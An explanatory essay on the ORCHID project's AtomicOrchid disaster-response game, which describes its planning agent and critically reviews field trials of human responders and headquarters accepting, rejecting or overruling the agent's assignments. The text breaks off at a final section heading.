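# Joel Fischer's research on human-agent collectives and disaster response in the ORCHID project

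## The ORCHID project, the AtomicOrchid game and its planning agent

Joel Fischer is a professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Nottingham. In the early 2010s, he and his colleagues studied what people do when a computer program tells them where to go and whom to work with during an emergency. They mainly used AtomicOrchid, a game in which players with smartphones run around a real campus to rescue virtual casualties from a virtual radioactive cloud. The work was part of ORCHID, a British research project from 2011 to 2015 on teams of people and software.

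### ORCHID and the human-agent collective

ORCHID brought together computer scientists at the universities of Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham. Nick Jennings of Southampton led the project, and Tom Rodden led the Nottingham group, where Fischer worked in the Mixed Reality Laboratory. ORCHID had £10 million in funding, according to Southampton's press release, *ORCHID project re-inventing our relationship with computers* (2015). Half came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder, and the rest from the project's partners, among them the defence company BAE Systems and the disaster-response charity Rescue Global. According to its final report, *The Science of Human-Agent Collectives* (2016), the project employed 50 research fellows and PhD students and produced 250 publications, on home energy and citizen science as well as disasters.

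According to the grant abstract in UKRI's *Human-Agent Collectives*, the project was funded because people would increasingly work in partnership with software instead of issuing commands to it, and without a science of such partnerships the resulting systems could be unsafe or unreliable. Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014), in *Communications of the ACM*, called this kind of partnership a human-agent collective, meaning a team of people and software agents (programs that act on their own initiative) in which control passes back and forth between them.

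Their example is set in the aftermath of a natural disaster. Rescuers send drones to photograph an area and instruct them not to disturb anyone until the job is done, but the drones run into difficulty in a tight space near a building and a human has to help. The operation grows to hundreds of people, so the coordinators leave more of the planning to software, then step back in when they notice that its estimates of how tired the crews are are wrong. Nobody fixes in advance who is in charge, unlike in most earlier systems, where the person was usually in command and the program was a tool.

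Jennings and colleagues called this shifting of control "flexible autonomy". They used "agile teaming" for the way such collectives would need to form small teams for one job, then break them up and form new ones for the next. They also saw that agile teaming might conflict with "natural human preferences for stability and trust". People may mind changing partners as often as an algorithm can, and the project could use AtomicOrchid to find out how much they mind.

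### Why the team built a game

Computer scientists had been writing programs to allocate rescue work for more than a decade, but had tested them almost entirely on simulated rescuers. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues explain the problem with this in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (2015), the main technical account of AtomicOrchid. In RoboCupRescue, the standard simulation platform, each rescuer is a program that understands every message perfectly and obeys every instruction from the allocation algorithm. Real rescuers may misread messages, get tired, or belong to an agency that takes its orders from somebody else, so a planner that scores very well in simulation can still fail when it first has to direct people.

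Researchers could not run tests in real disasters because a bad instruction could kill someone. In *AtomicOrchid* (2012), the first paper on the game, Fischer, Jiang and Moran proposed a mixed-reality game as a compromise between real disasters and simulation. Players move through a real place while their phones add virtual objects and events. They get out of breath, lose sight of each other and run short of time, which simulations reproduce poorly. Radiation suited the game because it is invisible, and a phone that clicks like a Geiger counter gives players about as much evidence of it as a real responder would have.

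The players were volunteers because professional responders were expensive and hard to get. Volunteers risk nothing by rejecting an instruction. Ramchurn and colleagues note that soldiers and firefighters may have training in obeying orders that medics and transport crews often lack. A student playing a soldier lacks this training too, so the game is probably better evidence of how untrained people take instructions from a program than of how an army unit would.

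### The rules of AtomicOrchid

The game takes place on about 400 by 400 metres of campus and lasts at most 30 minutes. In the later versions, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb, and a cloud of radioactive particles is spreading from the debris. The team developed the scenario in consultation with Rescue Global and Hampshire County Council.

Players on the ground, the field responders, each have one of four roles: medic, firefighter, soldier or transporter. Their job is to collect targets and carry them to a safe zone before the cloud arrives. No one can do this alone. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, in *AtomicOrchid* (2014), a short paper for a conference demonstration, list the pairs:

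- a victim needs a medic and a firefighter
- an animal needs a medic and a transporter
- fuel needs a soldier and a firefighter
- any other resource needs a soldier and a transporter

Each role therefore appears in two of the four pairs. After carrying a victim with a firefighter, a medic may be more useful joining a transporter on the far side of the field for the next target. The designers wanted players to have to repeatedly consider team reformation, which means leaving one partner to join another, during a single game.

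A field responder's phone shows the player's health, the radiation level at their position, and a map with the other responders, the targets and the safe zones. Separate screens show messages and, in versions with a planning agent, the current task assignment, which is a single instruction that names two responders and a target and has buttons to accept or reject it. One or more other players sit indoors at headquarters (HQ) and follow everyone's position and health on a map. Only HQ and the planning agent, when there is one, can see the cloud. Fischer and colleagues hid it from the field responders so that they and HQ would have to talk.

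A player's health starts at 100 and falls every second by 0.02 times the local radiation level, which ranges from 0 to 100. At the maximum level, a player loses 2 points a second and is out of the game in 50 seconds. At level 25, a player lasts 200 seconds. Players may therefore sensibly risk crossing the edge of the cloud to save time, but they will die if they walk through the middle.

In 2012 the game still had no agent. Fischer and colleagues expected matching roles to targets to become a bottleneck for human planners, and proposed adding an agent to help. It could send instructions to HQ, which would pass them on, or send them directly to the responders. The team eventually ran one version without an agent, one in which the agent instructed responders directly, and one in which HQ had to approve the agent's plans.

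### How the planning agent works

The planning agent is the program that decides which two responders should rescue which target. Ramchurn and colleagues modeled this problem as a multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of several actors making a series of decisions under uncertainty. They write its five parts as ⟨*I*, *S*, {*Aᵢ*}, *P*, *R*⟩.

*I* is the set of responders. *S* is the set of possible states of the game. Each state records the radiation at every point of a grid over the area, the health, position and current task of every responder, and the position and status of every target. *Aᵢ* is the set of actions responder *i* can take in one step: stay put, move to one of the eight neighbouring squares, or work on a target at the present square. *P* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions. It covers much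 of the uncertainty, since wind can push the cloud either way and a responder sent somewhere may arrive late or never set off. *R* is the reward, which the team gains when a target reaches a safe zone. The team loses a small amount for every action and receives a penalty when a responder's health reaches zero.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every responder in every state. Its value from a state *s* is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the game goes next:

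V(*s*) = R(*s*, π(*s*)) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) · V(*s′*)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The best policy is the one with the highest value from the starting state. In principle, a computer could find it by working through every state, but with 8 responders and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares, there are more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states, too many for any computer to list.

Ramchurn and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways. First, they plan only from the current state and ignore states that the game cannot reach from there. Eight responders can stand on the grid in 2,750⁸ ways, roughly 3 × 10²⁷, but in one step each can reach only nine squares, which leaves 9⁸ combinations, about 43 million. Second, the program decides who goes to which target before it works out how each person should walk there.

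For each unfinished target, the program lists every pair of available responders with the right roles. With two players in each role, each target has four possible teams, so 17 targets have 68. The program then estimates each team's value by simulating the game forward many times. In each run, the pair completes its target, collects a reward *r* and leaves the game in a new state *s′*. The team's score for that run is *r* + γV(*s′*), where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The team's value is its average score over all the runs.

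The term V(*s′*) is included because a rescue that leaves two people in a far corner is worth less than the same rescue ending near the next target. The program estimates this term with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of possible future assignments and samples paths through it, mostly along branches that have done well so far but sometimes along branches it has hardly tried. The estimate improves with more samples, but the program can stop at any moment and use what it has, which matters when people are waiting for instructions.

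**Choosing compatible teams.** The highest-valued teams usually overlap, since the same medic may appear in several of them. The agent picks teams that can work at the same time by solving an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible team *C* for each target has a variable *x* that is 1 if the plan uses the team and 0 if not. The agent maximises the sum of *x* · *v*(*C*), where *v*(*C*) is the team's estimated value, while giving each target at most one team and putting each responder in at most one. Off-the-shelf software solves problems of this size quickly.

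The agent then plans a route for each responder, using a smaller decision process with one actor, whose state holds only the cloud and that responder's position and health. Movement carries a small penalty and a high dose of radiation a large one, so the route goes around the cloud when the detour adds less penalty than the radiation would.

Ramchurn and colleagues compared the planner in simulation with two simpler methods, on a problem with 17 targets and 8 responders. In the greedy method, each responder heads for the nearest target they can work on, without coordination. The myopic method coordinates the responders but plans only for the current targets. The full planner completed 71% of the tasks, the myopic method 65% and the greedy method 41%. All the responders survived under the full planner, 25% under the myopic method and none under the greedy method.

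Those percentages come to 12, 11 and 7 of the 17 targets. Looking ahead gained only one target over the myopic method, but eight responders survived instead of two. That is a good reason to prefer the planner, although these simulated responders always followed instructions, and the game was designed to test the assumption that responders would.

### What happens when someone says no

A field responder can reject a task assignment. The planning agent then removes every team for that target that includes that person, and solves the integer programme again. An invented example shows how far one rejection can reach. Suppose there are four responders, one in each role, and four targets, and that the simulations have given the teams these values:

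| Target | Pair required | Value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | medic and firefighter | 10 |
| Fuel | soldier and firefighter | 9 |
| Animal | medic and transporter | 7 |
| Resource | soldier and transporter | 4 |

Only two plans keep all four people busy. The victim and the resource are worth 14 together, and the fuel and the animal are worth 16. The program picks the second plan, which leaves out the most valuable target. A responder who can see the injured victim on the map but not the sums may well find this odd.

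Now the medic rejects the animal. There is only one medic, so the plan can no longer include the animal. The fuel alone is worth 9, so the best remaining plan is the victim plus the resource, worth 14. All four people get a new target and a new partner. The soldier and the firefighter did not object, and may be halfway to the fuel when they get the instruction on their phones to split up. If one of them rejects the new assignment, the program has to plan again.

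The program also multiplies each team's value by a weight, normally 1.0, which can be raised for people who want to work together. In the example, any weight above 1.5 for the soldier and transporter would raise the resource's value from 4 to more than 6, and the program would choose the victim and the resource from the start.

The reject button, though, records only that this person will not do this task, whereas HQ can ask a responder why. If the medic objected to the transporter, the rule bars the medic from that animal with any partner, but the planning agent can still pair the two for the next animal. The rule also applies only after a rejection. To keep the simulations simple, the program estimates a team's value on the assumption that nobody will reject a task.

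### Planning for rejections in advance

Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, including Fischer, tried to fix this in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (2015). They object that replanning after each rejection is slow, that the new plan may be no more acceptable than the old one, and that a few rounds of replanning can leave the team with a poor plan. They instead build the chance of rejection into the plan from the beginning.

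Wu and colleagues start with a rejection model, which gives the probability that a particular group of responders will reject a given plan in a given state while the rest accept it. They then extend the state of the game with a count of how many times each person has rejected a plan in the current round of decisions. A rejection raises the count but does not otherwise change the game. Each person may reject up to *k* times, and once everybody has used up their rejections, the model treats the next plan as accepted. Real responders could reject more often than this, but earlier trials had shown that they do not keep rejecting indefinitely. Every rejection also carries a fixed cost, *C*.

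Suppose, using the four invented targets, that the fuel and animal plan is worth 16 but would break up two existing pairs and has an even chance of being rejected, while the victim and resource plan is worth 14 and is sure to be accepted. Offering the fuel and animal plan first gives 16 half the time and 14 − *C* the other half, where *C* is the penalty for a rejection. The average is 15 − *C*/2, which is more than 14 only if *C* is below 2. If *C* is above 2, the program should send the victim and resource plan straight away.

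The extra counts make the problem much larger. With 8 responders and *k* = 3, Wu and colleagues put the increase at 3⁸, or 6,561 times as many states (including zero as a possible count would make it 4⁸, or 65,536). Ordinary tree search does badly because it spends too much time exploring long chains in which people reject one plan after another and no one rescues anything. So Wu and colleagues search in two passes. The first assumes that people accept every plan. The second works backwards through the resulting tree, adds what would happen after each possible rejection, and lowers the value of plans that people are likely to reject. When someone does reject a plan, the program often has the next one ready.

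In simulation, with randomly generated preferences and 1,000 runs per method, the two-pass planner scored at least 28.3 points more than replanning, out of a maximum of 170. Wu and colleagues report this as a 16.6% improvement, calculated as a percentage of the maximum rather than of replanning's score. Replanning also took considerably longer to compute. Ordinary tree search on the same extended problem needed 10,000 simulations to reach about the same value as the two-pass planner did with 200.

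Wu and colleagues had no ready-made model of when real players would reject a plan, so they trained one on their earlier trials, in which players had rejected only assignments that would split an existing team or pair someone with a more distant partner. They updated the model during play as people accepted and rejected plans. They then ran AtomicOrchid twice, with eight new players each time. The group whose agent simply replanned rejected 8 plans, completed 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes and finished with an average health of 80%. The group with the two-pass planner rejected none, completed 80% in 17 minutes and lost no health.

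The method should produce no rejections because it tends to keep existing pairs together, but an easygoing group of eight would also reject nothing under any planner. If the game had about as many targets as the simulation, the difference of five percentage points in tasks is only one target. Wu and colleagues say the two runs were not meant to be statistically conclusive, and they could not have been with a single group per method.

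## Trials without the agent and with the agent instructing responders directly

### The version without an agent

Before adding the planning agent, the Nottingham team studied how people organised the rescues themselves. *Supporting Team Coordination on the Ground* (Fischer, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports two pilots, the first testing the rules on 12 people with paper maps and the second testing a phone version on 20 visitors to a university open day. For the main trials, the team recruited 18 volunteers, mostly students, and paid them £15 each. Seven played in one session and 11 in another. The researchers assigned all roles at random, including those at HQ. HQ took at least two people per session, which left at most five responders in the field in the first session and nine in the second.

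The first group rescued 7 of the 16 targets in half an hour and lost two players to radiation. The second rescued 9 and lost one.

HQ sent 43 messages telling particular people to team up or rescue a particular target. To find out how responders handled these messages, the researchers filmed HQ and four of the field teams, matched the video to the game's logs, and used interaction analysis, the close study of video and transcripts to find how people organise what they do together. The responders talked about only 15 of the messages. They ignored one of these because they were busy with another task, and four matched what they had already decided to do. They chose to follow the other ten, but got six of them wrong.

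Some responders may have read messages silently, so more than 15 messages may have reached someone. Even so, HQ's instructions led to only two of the 16 rescues. The responders arranged the other 14 among themselves.

In one failed rescue, HQ sent two players, a soldier identified as KY and a firefighter identified as D2, to fetch fuel. It then told them to walk fast to "the junction" and come straight back. D2 asked, "Which junction is that?", but nobody put the question to HQ. By then the radioactive cloud had covered the fuel, and HQ sent no correction. D2 left as his exposure rose. KY and another firefighter, JH, ran into the cloud anyway because HQ had told them to. Their phones showed the maximum radiation level, and they ran out again without the fuel. JH said, "I blame our HQ."

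Fischer and colleagues found the same faults elsewhere in the two sessions. Players knew the campus to different degrees, so landmarks confused some and compass directions confused others. Messages went out of date within minutes but stayed on the screen, where they looked the same as current ones. Responders rarely acknowledged instructions, so HQ had to watch their icons on the map to tell whether they were complying. Of 34 requests for information, 22 got no reply.

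Arranging a rescue face to face was much easier. A firefighter waiting at a drop-off zone asked the next arrivals, "Any soldiers?" One was, and the two looked at his phone, ruled out a target that another pair seemed to be heading for, and set off for a different one. HQ did help with information about the cloud. When it warned of a new leak, a player read the message aloud and a group of five changed their route.

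*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, describes how the team changed the game before the next trials. They put a time on every message, numbered every target, and added the planning agent and the buttons for accepting or rejecting a task.

### How often players followed the agent

In the version the team called on-the-loop, the agent instructed responders directly. HQ could send text messages and look at the assignments, but could not change or stop them. In *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, Jiang, Fischer and colleagues describe two sessions they ran with 16 new volunteers, again mostly students, who all worked in the field. A colleague of the researchers staffed HQ in each session to imitate an experienced coordinator. The two groups rescued 12 and 11 of the 16 targets.

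The agent sent 51 instructions, and the researchers checked on the video and in the logs whether the players acted on them:

| Situation when the instruction arrived | Instructions | Followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished, same partner for the next one | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Task finished, new partner for the next one | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Task still under way | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| All | 51 | 30 | 59% |

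Successful cases were typically uneventful. In one, PC and CR dropped off a target, and seven seconds later PC received an instruction on her phone to go with CR to target 22. CR thought they had already done that one, but PC pointed to where it was, and they went and fetched it.

Counting button presses gives different totals, because players often acted on an instruction without pressing anything. Both partners pressed accept for 24 assignments and completed 15 of those. They rejected 11. The remaining 16 or so (the papers differ by one) got no response or an incomplete one, but players completed six of them. A program that relied on the accept button alone would have underestimated compliance.

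Players followed only one of the 17 instructions to join a partner who was out of sight or far away. They rejected 11 with the button and let the other five lapse. Ramchurn and colleagues analysed the same sessions and found that the suggested partners were on average 12 metres apart in accepted assignments and 86 metres apart in rejected ones. Walking 86 metres takes about a minute, unless the campus lake or the cloud is in the way, so the effort is unlikely to have been the players' only objection.

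Established partners are normally side by side, so the 17 distant cases presumably all belong to the table's second and third rows. Players followed nine of the 28 instructions in those rows. Excluding the distant cases leaves 11 instructions, of which players followed eight. Some of these may have changed only the target and kept the partner, but players seem to have often accepted a change of plan when the new partner was nearby.

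The trials cannot show whether distance or interruption led people to reject instructions, because all 11 rejections involved a distant partner and 10 also came in the middle of a task. The 51 instructions were also not independent, because they went to two groups of eight people who could talk to each other. One pair was so annoyed by an interruption that they agreed to ignore the agent altogether, and a few such decisions could change the percentages a lot.

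### Two failed changes of partner

LT was at a drop-off zone with three other players when HQ suggested that she run to target 10 with a firefighter. Four seconds later the agent told her to join NK and go to target 16. CR, standing next to her, offered to go to 10 with her. "Mine is 16," she said. HQ then also advised against target 10, and soon afterwards the agent reassigned her to target 15 with a partner called NW, who was nowhere in sight.

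LT called out the new number, but nobody took it up. While the others discussed where to go next, she paced at the edge of the group, turning towards them and away again. She left only after NW sent a message asking where she was and CR pointed it out to her. CR offered to come along for company, and she accepted. It took her two minutes to find NW, who by then had another task.

LT apparently meant to obey the instruction, since she turned down another offer in order to follow it. She had a live map of everyone's location. Jiang and colleagues attributed the failure to her attachment to the people around her, her trouble finding someone out of sight, and her failure to answer NW's message.

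The other case began well. AW and HB had been walking towards target 44 for 17 seconds when the agent told them to swap partners with another pair, KD and AR, who were still in view at the drop-off zone, so that AW would go to 44 with KD. AW and HB turned round at the same moment, walked back and changed partners without arguing.

About 25 seconds after AW and KD set off, the agent reversed the swap. AW laughed and started back. KD suggested that they "just decline and carry on", and both pressed reject. Fifteen seconds later, the agent assigned AW to target 46 with someone else. "Do they know we are already on the task?" asked KD. Six seconds after that, the agent gave AW a new target with a new partner, LC, and this time he went. KD proposed that they go to 46 together, but AW said he had a new task with LC. KD then discovered that he had no task himself and followed AW anyway.

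The reject button probably made things worse. AW pressed it so that he could continue to target 44 with KD, but the assignment he rejected was also for target 44, with HB. Players could not be assigned a target for one minute after rejecting it, so AW could not be sent back to target 44 with KD during that time. Jiang and colleagues report that some players thought rejecting an assignment would restore the previous one, while others expected to keep the target and get a new partner.

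### The social cost of re-forming teams

The planning agent accounted for the distance people had to travel, but not for their having to leave one partner and join another. In a project poster, *Explore social issues around planning support agent through mixed reality game*, Jiang, Fischer and colleagues (2014) described switching partners as having a social cost. In their later paper on both agent versions, Fischer and colleagues define this cost as the extra coordination needed to re-form a team, including delays from discussion, disagreement and rejected tasks.

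Reassigning players is difficult partly because of politeness. People do not usually leave someone they are working with without giving a reason, and "my phone told me to" is easier to say when the other person has just received a similar instruction. AW and HB got new partners at the same time and parted easily. When only AW got a new assignment, KD was left with nothing to do and the two argued. Players also grew reluctant to abandon a task once they had put time into it.

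They felt much less obligation to people they could not see. AW and KD discussed the reversed swap but sent no message to HB and AR, the partners they were turning down. Each rejection made the agent replan for the whole team, so players on the other side of the campus could find that their task had changed for no apparent reason. Jiang and colleagues counted 25 rounds of replanning, six of them caused by rejections. Ramchurn and colleagues give 32 and eight for what appear to be the same sessions, but rejections caused about a quarter of the rounds in both counts. The other rounds followed completed rescues, so one pair's success could also interrupt another pair's work.

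Ramchurn and colleagues were more positive about the reject button. They reported that nine of the 11 rejections led to a new plan that fitted the player's existing team, and that the other two needed only one more rejection. They believe that players without the button would have ignored the agent. This may well be true of the player who rejects an instruction, but Jiang and colleagues also considered the other players, who had to read and discuss the new instructions. They found no sign that players knew how a rejection affected others.

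They recommended moving both members of a pair at the same time, avoiding interruptions, and showing players how a rejection would affect the rest of the team. They did not estimate the social cost in minutes or lost targets, which a planner would need to weigh it against a shorter walk. The later planner by Wu and colleagues uses a fixed penalty for each rejection as a rough substitute, but this would not cover a case like LT's, where time was lost to hesitating and then looking for someone.

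### Could headquarters overrule the agent?

The two main papers on these sessions disagree about HQ. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a sensible division of labour, in which the agent handled the routine assignments and HQ supervised. HQ opened the display of the agent's assignments 57 times. Of HQ's 68 messages telling people to do something, 52 were about avoiding radiation or finding a safe route. Of the other 16, which were about who should rescue what, six repeated the agent's instruction, five added to it and five contradicted it. Ramchurn and colleagues judged it "particularly effective" that HQ could watch the agent at some times and bypass it at others.

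Jiang and colleagues found that the field responders carried out five of those 16 messages. They concluded that HQ was "unable to effectively override the agent" when it wanted to. HQ had only a general chat channel, while the agent's instructions appeared on each player's screen with a named partner and target.

AW followed the agent's instruction to go to target 44 despite HQ's warning that it was out of reach. HQ gave the warning just before the first swap of partners, and four seconds later the agent assigned the target to AW again. He told KD about the warning, added "I got it again, so, let's try", and they set off. HQ later repeated that they would not get there.

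HQ's judgment was sometimes better than the agent's. The agent had calculated that the cloud would cover one target before anyone could reach it, but HQ told responders to go anyway. They rescued the target because they could run faster than the agent had assumed. This is good evidence that a person watching the map can catch an error in the agent's assumptions. But the rescue also depended on the responders reading the message and choosing to act on it, which they did for fewer than a third of HQ's task messages.

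Jiang and colleagues have the better case on whether HQ could overrule the agent, because the count of five in 16 is hard to dispute. Ramchurn and colleagues say it is unclear whether the players would have done better by sticking to the agent's plan when HQ intervened. Their account of HQ's move from assigning tasks to giving warnings is better supported. The people at HQ said that they trusted the agent and felt they were supporting it, though as colleagues of its designers they were probably easier to convince than an outside commander would be. HQ's weak position was one reason the team gave it the power of approval in the next version.

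### Did the agent improve the results?

Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that people working with the agent completed more tasks, and more efficiently, than people who did all the planning themselves. They compare one session without the agent to the two with it:

| Session | Targets rescued (of 16) | Average final health | Lowest final health |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Agent, first group | 12 | 91 | 64 |
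| Agent, second group | 11 | 72 | 41 |

The differences are large, especially in health, and are in the same direction as those in the earlier simulations. But the first row is problematic because Ramchurn and colleagues describe a single no-agent session with eight field responders, yet give message counts that are the totals for both of the 2014 sessions. Fischer and colleagues report 57 instructions from HQ in one session and 32 in the other, while Ramchurn and colleagues report 89 in one. The counts of factual statements from HQ (25 and 8, against 33) and from the field (2 and 4, against 6) add up in the same way. The 43 task messages, the 15 that players discussed and the two that led to a rescue are also totals for both sessions. The published article repeats the accepted manuscript's account of the 43 messages.

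The papers report different numbers of rescues. The 2014 paper reports 16 over two sessions, 14 of them arranged by the responders, while Ramchurn and colleagues report eight, six of them without instructions from HQ. They may have averaged the rescues from the two sessions (seven and nine) and summed the messages, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The published article also says that 43 of 68 HQ instructions in the sessions without the agent were about tasks. However, the manuscript counts 89 HQ instructions in those sessions, and 68 is the total for the two sessions with the agent.

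If the no-agent figures do come from the 2014 sessions, several things besides the agent changed. The earlier players had no numbered targets and no times on their messages. Volunteers ran HQ in those sessions, while a colleague of the researchers ran it in the agent sessions. One of the earlier groups had at most five people in the field, enough for two pairs at a time, while each agent group had eight. The larger of the earlier groups is the fairer comparison, and it rescued nine targets, while the agent groups rescued 12 and 11. Better maps and a more experienced HQ could plausibly explain some of that gap and some of the difference in health.

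Ramchurn and colleagues say they ran the trials to gain insight and did not aim for statistical significance. In their published article, they also limit the claim about performance to settings like this one, where the agent can model the responders' priorities very precisely, and suggest that human judgement may matter more in a less well-defined emergency.

The confusion matters less for the change in HQ's workload. HQ's task messages fell from 43 to 16, and if the 43 do cover both of the 2014 sessions, each count comes from two sessions. Players who ran HQ without the agent said that assigning tasks and tracking the cloud at the same time had overloaded them.

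## Trials in which headquarters approved the agent's plans

In the on-the-loop version, HQ could only send text messages, and players often missed or ignored them. In the next version, which Fischer and colleagues called in-the-loop, HQ had to approve each of the agent's assignments before it reached the field responders' phones. The team tried this version in two sessions.

### How HQ controlled the plan

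Two people now worked at HQ. One watched the map, the cloud and the players' health on the screen from the previous version. The other, the operator, had a new screen with a live map on the left and two columns on the right, one for assignments awaiting approval and one for assignments already sent.

The agent now made a plan only when the operator pressed a button, rather than whenever someone finished or rejected a task, as it had before. The new assignments appeared in the waiting column, and the operator could change them by dragging players and targets. The screen allowed only valid assignments, in which the two players had the right roles for the target and neither had another task. The operator then approved everything in the column with a single button.

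The operator could also tick "keep" next to an assignment, and the agent would plan the rest around it. Another button stopped a task in an emergency. Beside each assignment that had been sent, the screen showed whether the pair of players had accepted it, rejected it or not answered, and the operator could exchange messages with that pair alone.

Field responders kept their accept and reject buttons, but a rejection no longer made the agent replan for everybody. It only sent a request to HQ, which decided whether to ask for a new plan.

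### What happened to the assignments

Over the two sessions the agent proposed 45 assignments. HQ approved 34 of them unedited and changed or discarded the other 11. It also made five of its own, sending out 39 in total. Both players accepted 30 of these. Players rejected one, and the remaining eight got no answer or an answer from only one partner. The responders completed 28.

After sending the assignments, HQ cancelled five and overrode another five. Together with the one rejection, these add up to 11, the number of assignments that players never completed. If these are the same 11, as seems likely, ten failed because HQ withdrew or replaced them, and only one because players refused.

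Headquarters approved about three quarters of the agent's proposals without changes. The plans may have been good, or nobody may have been checking them, and the control room video shows examples of both.

### HQ's corrections, good and bad

In one session, MV and XW were carrying target 43 to a drop-off zone. The second HQ player saw that they would then be well placed to fetch target 36 and asked the operator to send them there. The operator agreed, pointing to 36 on the screen. About a minute later, the pair dropped off target 43 and the operator asked the agent for a plan. The agent proposed sending them to 36. The operator said "36, yes" and approved the plan two seconds after it appeared.

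Fischer and colleagues present this as a typical case. The quick approval was still a real check, because HQ had reached its own answer before seeing the agent's. The agent's contribution is less clear, since HQ could evidently have planned this rescue without it. MV and XW got their instruction 18 seconds after the drop-off, although HQ had settled on it more than a minute earlier. The operator had nowhere to record a future assignment and had to remember it.

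HQ's best correction concerned CE and KH, who were on their way to target 03. They had not both pressed accept, so the agent treated them as free and, when the operator asked for a new plan, reassigned them to target 06. "What? Why am I getting?" said the operator, who then noticed the missing acceptance. The pair's position and direction on the map showed that they were already doing the first task. The operator ticked "keep", asked for another plan, which kept them on target 03, and approved it 24 seconds after the first request. CE and KH carried on without knowing about the proposed reassignment. In the on-the-loop version, the new instruction would have gone straight to their phones and interrupted them.

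This mistake was probably easy for the agent to make, since players often skipped the accept button. A person looking at the map could see it at once, but a program that checked which way people were walking could also have detected it. The case is therefore weaker evidence for human approval than it looks, though it is good evidence that HQ could now intervene effectively.

The worst correction came at the start of a game, while all the players stood at a drop-off zone waiting for their first tasks. The agent proposed four assignments. The operator said, "Why, it is stupid," replaced three of the four targets with the ones closest to the radioactive cloud, and approved the result. The operator explained the idea to the other HQ player only afterwards, saying, "I think we should get the far ones first." Two players "died" trying to rescue a target from the cloud, HQ cancelled two assignments,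 and the players completed only one of the three that the operator had changed.

The idea made some sense, because the cloud would presumably reach those targets first and leaving them until later could mean losing them. A similar gamble by HQ had succeeded in an on-the-loop session, but that one involved a single target, whereas this operator committed three pairs at once and could not see what the agent had calculated about the radiation. Nobody knows how the agent's own plan would have turned out. These three changes also seem to make up most of the five assignments that HQ made by hand, so the trials offer very little evidence about how well people planned once they took over.

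At other times HQ did too little. Fischer and colleagues saw HQ quickly approve some plans, without discussion, that then made players change partners unnecessarily. They call this complacency, meaning that people who have learned to trust an automatic system stop noticing its occasional failures. They do not say how often it happened. Speed and silence are weak signs of complacency, since "36, yes" took only two seconds. The unnecessary partner changes are a better sign, because HQ had a way to prevent them and had used it for CE and KH.

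The screen may have encouraged this. Approving a whole plan took one click, while correcting it meant spotting the problem, switching to the editing mode and dragging things around. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

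### Did approval improve the results?

Fischer and colleagues compare the two versions by how many assignments players accepted and how many they completed. The table also includes the other responses and the number of targets rescued.

| | On-the-loop | In-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by both players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Rejected | 11 (22%) | 1 (3%) |
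| No response, or only one | 16 (31%) | 8 (21%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The rises in acceptance and completion are both statistically significant (p = .003 for each). Fischer and colleagues conclude that players are more likely to accept assignments that a person has confirmed or modified, and that this arrangement improves completion. Yet players rescued about the same share of targets in both versions.

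Both results can be true because the completion rate is a share of the assignments sent, and in the in-the-loop version HQ decided which ones to send. For example, HQ rejected the agent's proposal to move CE and KH to target 06, so it is not among the 39. In the on-the-loop version, the agent would have sent it. If the pair had ignored it and rescued target 03 anyway, they would still have rescued one target, but the researchers would have counted one completed assignment and one failure, for a completion rate of 50% instead of 100%.

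Counting all 50 assignments the agent or HQ proposed, including those HQ never sent, lowers acceptance in the in-the-loop version to 60% and completion to 56%. Both are still higher than the on-the-loop figures, but the same kind of test gives p-values of about .20 and .14. This count is harsh on HQ, whose job was to reject bad assignments, because sparing players a pointless instruction has some value even if it rescues nobody. But the lower figures do mean that much of the improvement came from HQ removing assignments before players could fail to complete them.

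Each in-the-loop game probably had 20 targets (40 over two sessions), compared with 16 in the on-the-loop games. The in-the-loop players therefore rescued more targets (28 against 23) but a slightly smaller share. The targets were probably also closer together, since the area was similar in size, so it is hard to credit HQ with the extra five rescues. The in-the-loop version did worse on safety, with two deaths that followed directly from HQ's edits, compared with none in the two on-the-loop sessions.

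Other things changed besides the approval step. The new phone app showed a player's current assignment on the map, while the old one gave it as text. Fischer and colleagues think this greatly reduced confusion about who and where a player's partner was, and they attribute the better results at least partly to the interface. HQ also had an extra person. The planner may have been different too. Ramchurn and colleagues describe the simpler one in their account of the on-the-loop sessions, while the later paper describes the two-pass planner, which tends to keep existing pairs together.

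About two thirds of the rise in acceptance came from players rejecting assignments less often, and the rest from fewer assignments going unanswered. Players may have rejected less because HQ had already removed the assignments they would have disliked. They may also have seen less point in rejecting, since a rejection was now only a request for HQ to reconsider.

The significance tests treat the 90 assignments as independent, but they came from only four sessions, and one operator's habits could affect every assignment in a session. Even if both in-the-loop sessions had done better than both on-the-loop sessions, chance alone would produce that result one time in six.

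Fischer and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They warn that changes to the interface and differences between groups may have confounded the comparison, and they offer the statistics as a supplement to their analysis of the video. They say that the findings "should not be overgeneralised" and that another arrangement might have performed better and lost fewer players. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the evaluation has "shown" a benefit from approval, which is too strong. The recordings support the more modest claim that HQ could now change the agent's plans when it wanted to, sometimes for the better.

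### Would better information make approval more careful?

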